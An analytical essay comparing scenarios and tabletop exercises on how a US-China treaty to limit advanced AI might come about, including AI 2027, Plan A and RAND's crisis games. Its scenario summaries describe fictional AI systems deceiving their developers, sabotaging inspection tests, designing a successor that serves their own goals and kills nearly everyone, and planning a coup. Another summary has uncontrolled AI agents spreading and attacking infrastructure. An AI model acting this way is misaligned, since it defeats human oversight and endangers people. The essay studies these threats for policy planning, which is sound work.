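The AI Futures Project published the best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues), in April 2025. Millions of people have read it, including the US vice-president, JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox in their introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview about the group's later work. Five people wrote it, aiming to predict events accurately and drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It has two endings and recommends neither as a plan.

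A treaty first comes up in August 2027, when AI already does most of OpenBrain's research. American diplomats consider what an arms control agreement might look like, but the White House would rather extend its lead. China, which has 10 per cent of the world's computing power for AI while American companies have 70 per cent, wants a treaty, but its approaches fail. In October a whistleblower reveals evidence that OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, is working against the company. European leaders demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits according to their choice.

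In the race ending, the committee continues development. China's developers are falling further behind and its own experts have frightened its leader, so he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's executives ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he sides with them. By 2029 both countries have built large arsenals of new weapons. To end the arms race, their AI systems propose replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which they say will serve both nations. They have designed it to serve their own goals, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

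In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds weaker models whose reasoning people can read, so it loses its lead. The president then transfers most of the computing power of five other American companies to OpenBrain, giving it five times as much as DeepCent. China fears it will never catch up and considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown.

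By December 2027 engineers in both countries have worked on the technology needed to enforce a limit. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but they agree on nothing. Neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither is sure that the technology would catch the other cheating. At a summit in June 2028, the American delegation warns that China's AI is probably deceiving its makers and offers tests that China can run in its own data centres. The AI passes, the Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests, and the summit fails.

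A month later, the two countries' superintelligent AI systems negotiate the deal between themselves. Public support for a deal and unease about the speed of AI development help both governments to accept it. The systems will design a new AI (again called Consensus-1) whose overriding purpose is to uphold the treaty, and chips that can run nothing else. Both countries replace their old chips gradually and at the same pace, under international monitoring, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. Inspectors do not have to find every chip, because once most chips in each country run the new AI, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat its own country's machines in a civil war.

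In the scenario, China gets much less than it thinks. The White House knows that China's AI has secretly offered to betray the country in return for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030, the Communist Party falls in a coup that AI systems on both sides spent years planning.

The chip replacement avoids a weakness of training caps, which a cheater could evade with a small number of hidden chips. But it depends on superintelligence, which many supporters of a treaty want to prevent. It also requires each government to install hardware that its rival's AI helped to design. Planners can learn little about the timing of ordinary diplomacy from the story, which moves from a failed summit to a treaty in a month and leaves out the US Senate. The failed talks of December 2027 are more useful because the main obstacle is political, even though engineers have already been working on enforcement.

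### What the authors changed, and what events changed

Kokotajlo and colleagues have since added several notes to the scenario. In July 2025 they reported that their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human coders was now a year and a half later. In November they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their median dates were somewhat later. In December they replaced a graph of progress on coding tasks because they had generated the original incorrectly.

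*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, changes two assumptions from the group's earlier scenario. OpenBrain now has two American rivals only a month behind it, because several companies were competing for the lead in early 2026. The new scenario also questions whether a company that found its best model untrustworthy would shut it down. Both changes make an agreement less likely. A president who wanted to slow AI development would have to restrain three companies at once, each worried about the other two, before offering China anything.

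Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, credits it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) with foreseeing how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. He is not a neutral judge, but the prediction was specific. *AI 2027* was too pessimistic about diplomacy. In the scenario, the United States has not yet approached China about AI by August 2027, but the two governments actually agreed to a dialogue in May 2026 and a warning channel that September. The scenario has so far matched events on limits to AI, since Washington has preferred to keep its lead.

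### Scenarios of 2026 that include an agreement

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a scenario in which people make a US-China deal before superintelligence exists. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the two countries agree in 2029 to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" during which several companies in several countries keep developing AI, but gradually.

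The deal would ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI speeds up its own development. The participants would spend the extra decade working out how to control AI and distributing the power it brings more widely. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence calls the plan an arms control deal that would let each country take its time over safety without worrying that the other was racing ahead. Rodriguez and Cox note that economic growth would still roughly double every year under the deal.

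Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. He reports that individual authors gave Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. They also estimated a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the first figures do not already allow for collapse, the chance of a deal that works for a decade is about 2 to 8 per cent.

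Friedman's objection is a good reason not to treat Plan A as evidence that a treaty is coming. The scenario can still help test the treaty's design, because a writer who has to describe each year of a slowdown is more likely to notice when two of its rules conflict. The date matters politically, since a deal in 2029 would be up to Trump's successor.

RAND, a non-profit research organisation in California, published eight scenarios about AGI. In one of them, "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development, which goes much further than governments went after Chernobyl. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels imagines a future in which major incidents remain rare and support grows through the OECD for a voluntary biosecurity framework. This is closer to the AI agreements that governments have usually made.

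### A dozen advisers and one president

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI has a theory of how to bring about a treaty, with dates that can be checked against events. Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and entrepreneur, convened the group in 2024 and named it after the failed American plan of 1946. It has ten member organisations, including PauseAI, and spends about $7,500 a month.

Guerreschi argues that a treaty would achieve nothing without the United States and China. Xi has repeatedly called for global governance of AI, so Guerreschi thinks Trump is the one who still has to be persuaded, and that about a dozen people could do it. They include Vance, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Guerreschi believes that most of the influential people he has studied are privately uncomfortable with an unrestrained race. The Coalition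 planned for three or four of them to approach Trump together and present a treaty as his legacy. Guerreschi thought conditions might be better in 2025–2027 than at any later time he could foresee, and he expected four Trump–Xi summits in 2026, beginning in April.

To prepare, the Coalition wrote a 356-page memo with profiles of its targets and advice on how to persuade each one. In October 2025 Guerreschi's team toured Silicon Valley and Washington and made contact with 23 officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

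If the Miami meeting takes place as planned, Guerreschi will have been right about the number of summits, although the first came in May. The Coalition published an open letter to Trump the day before he arrived in Beijing. None of the three meetings so far has started a treaty negotiation.

Several people whom the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI had profiled spoke out in 2026. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei addressed the UN Security Council, and Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical on AI. The Coalition hoped the Church would do more, and in *The ASI Race*, its draft programme for a symposium in Rome, it asked whether the Vatican could help lead a treaty effort. Trump nonetheless said he wanted to leave AI where it was.

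This counts against the theory but doesn't refute it, because Guerreschi had in mind a private, coordinated approach rather than public speeches. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI does not report such an approach in its updates. By the autumn it had "working channels" to four of its twelve targets. It had sought up to $400,000 by the end of January to carry out its plan, but in the autumn it asked for $30,000 to cover the next 90 days. After a roundtable in Washington in September, it turned to private consultations about what a treaty should contain.

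The assumption about Xi is weaker than the one about advisers. Xi has endorsed global governance and human control, but he has not offered to open Chinese data centres to inspectors. Guerreschi wants a treaty that reliably prevents superintelligence and reduces the concentration of wealth and power, which is more than either leader has proposed. A persuaded president would still have to win over the Senate. Norman Cousins, a private citizen, helped Kennedy towards a test ban treaty in 1963, but Kennedy already wanted one and had a draft.

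### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build advanced AI, in which participants play the American and Chinese governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years found that players often made international agreements but had trouble keeping them. Companies' interests clashed with those of governments, weak cybersecurity affected who was ahead, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

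The facilitators concluded that cooperation between states was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. This conclusion applies to the game, whose rules reflect its designers' beliefs about how dangerous a race would be. It is based on what facilitators noticed across many sessions, so it does not reliably show how often players cooperated or kept their promises.

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise suggests that it matters which country is cautious. In one session, the American government was unusually alarmed and competent, and it led an international pause that kept people in control. In another, the Chinese government was the alarmed and competent one, while the other players behaved as they were expected to in real life, and the AI side won easily. A participant in both sessions thought that China had much less leverage than the United States. Two sessions are weak evidence, but they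 cast doubt on scenarios in which Beijing starts a slowdown that Washington does not want.

### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has run many more games. By October 2025, its staff had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Girven, who describes the programme's goal as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts its number of simulations in the hundreds. In the standard exercise, ten to sixteen people spend two hours advising the US president on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They usually play members of the president's cabinet-level security committee. A facilitator briefs them, asks what they recommend, and then tells them how the crisis has developed.

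*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario with 50 players, 17 of them current or former US officials. A cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible until a week later, when investigators trace the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading around the world.

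Whether players wanted to work with China depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, players considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players thought they might need a broad coalition that included China. If rogue AI agents were responsible, players thought the United States would have to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks. Players saw that the government could not easily mobilise against China while working closely with it, so they wanted faster ways to trace an attack. They also listed steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

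The July 2026 break-ins by AI models were a far milder test. The companies disclosed the incidents themselves, so Washington did not have to wonder whether China was behind them. Two months later, Washington proposed the warning channel, which is consistent with the players' reasoning.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise about a race instead of an attack. Players learned that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some American advantage for an understanding with China. Players reacted to the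 same news in opposite ways, which suggests that an alarming breakthrough alone would not produce an agreement.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Even after this disaster, players still debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning, which a country can largely build without a treaty.

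RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a mathematical model of the race to include dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. Root finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of AGI. In both the model and the exercises, players have a reason to cooperate only once they believe in a shared danger.

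Players in these exercises can decide to approach Beijing, but they are all on the American side, so the exercises cannot show whether China would refuse, ask for chips in return or leak the offer. Players also do not face voters or senators, and two hours is enough time to choose a policy but not to negotiate a text. RAND looked for participants with experience of AI or national security, who may take the danger more seriously than a real cabinet would. In the second round of the Robot Insurgency exercise, the designers told players that AI agents were to blame, which governments in a real crisis might argue about for months.

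### The accounts compared

| Account | Trigger | First movers | First commitment | Assumed date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | China fears a permanent American lead, and war threatens | The two countries' AI systems | Replace chips with ones that enforce the treaty | July 2028 | Superintelligence comes before the treaty |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A build-up of AI-designed weapons | The two countries' AI systems | Stop the build-up and adopt a joint AI | 2029 | The systems deceive both governments |
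| Plan A | Both governments decide to act | United States and China | A verified slowdown | 2029 | It assumes the political change it needs |
| Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI | Advisers persuade Trump | Trump and Xi | A treaty that prevents superintelligence | 2025–2027 | It depends on two leaders and assumes Xi's consent |
| Intelligence Rising | Differs between games | Players acting for governments and companies | Differs between games | Differs between games | The evidence comes from facilitators' observations |
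| RAND, Robot Insurgency | AI agents attack infrastructure | United States | Work with China to lock down networks | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nobody plays China |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | China starts a crash programme, and a US company announces AGI | United States | An understanding with China, which only some players wanted | 12–18 months ahead | Nobody plays China |

In most of these accounts, governments start with a demanding commitment, whereas the real talks of 2026 started with a warning line. The writers may have skipped modest steps that would make a dull story. They may also expect AI to advance too fast for governments to take those steps first.

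### An illustrative tree from January 2027

The four pathways below are illustrations, not forecasts, and have no assigned probabilities. All start in January 2027 with a US–China dialogue, an unfinished warning channel and no limit on frontier AI.

On the gradual path, the United States and China agree in the spring on what counts as a reportable incident and name the officials who will answer the hotline. Their testers compare testing methods that autumn. In 2028 each government confidentially tells the other about its largest data centres. The American president who takes office in January 2029 then decides whether to let Chinese inspectors into a few of the American centres and negotiate a cap on training.

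The crisis path begins in August 2027, when AI agents shut down hospitals in the United States, China and several other countries. American and Chinese investigators publish the same explanation within weeks. Both leaders halt their countries' largest training runs for six months, and governments adopt a duty to report serious incidents by the end of the year. Negotiators then try to agree on a permanent cap before the halt expires or the public loses interest.

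A coalition could also move first. In this scenario, Norway invites governments to sign a treaty in Oslo by the end of 2028. Members begin sharing incident reports and test results as soon as the treaty enters into force, but the limits on training take effect only after the United States and China have ratified it. In the meantime, members pay for trials of inspection equipment in their own data centres.

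On the path without a treaty, the warning line is never staffed, and each government regulates its own companies or leaves them alone. This could end in an uncontrolled race. It could also turn out well if AI advances slowly or domestic rules prove sufficient. Sceptics who expect China to cheat would prefer this path to a treaty.

Certain public events would show that the world was moving from one path to another.

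| From | To | Observable event |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual steps | No treaty | The tariff truce collapses, and the two governments cancel the AI dialogue |
| Gradual steps | Crisis | Either government uses the warning line to report an incident that has caused deaths in both countries |
| Crisis | Gradual steps | The leaders order officials to draft limits and set a date for finishing |
| Crisis | No treaty | Washington and Beijing publish conflicting accounts of who was responsible |
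| Coalition | Gradual steps | The United States and China adopt the coalition's definitions in their own talks |
| Coalition | No treaty | The signing date passes without the Netherlands, South Korea or any other important supplier of chips or chipmaking machines |
| No treaty | Gradual steps | Congress passes limits that take effect once China accepts equivalent ones |
| No treaty | Coalition | A government invites others to sign a treaty by a fixed date |

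The paths can also combine. If the coalition had drafted a text in Oslo and tested inspection equipment by the end of 2028, and a serious accident followed in 2029, Washington and Beijing could start from that draft. They would still have to agree on the size of the cap and who could inspect their data centres, because only they could make those concessions.
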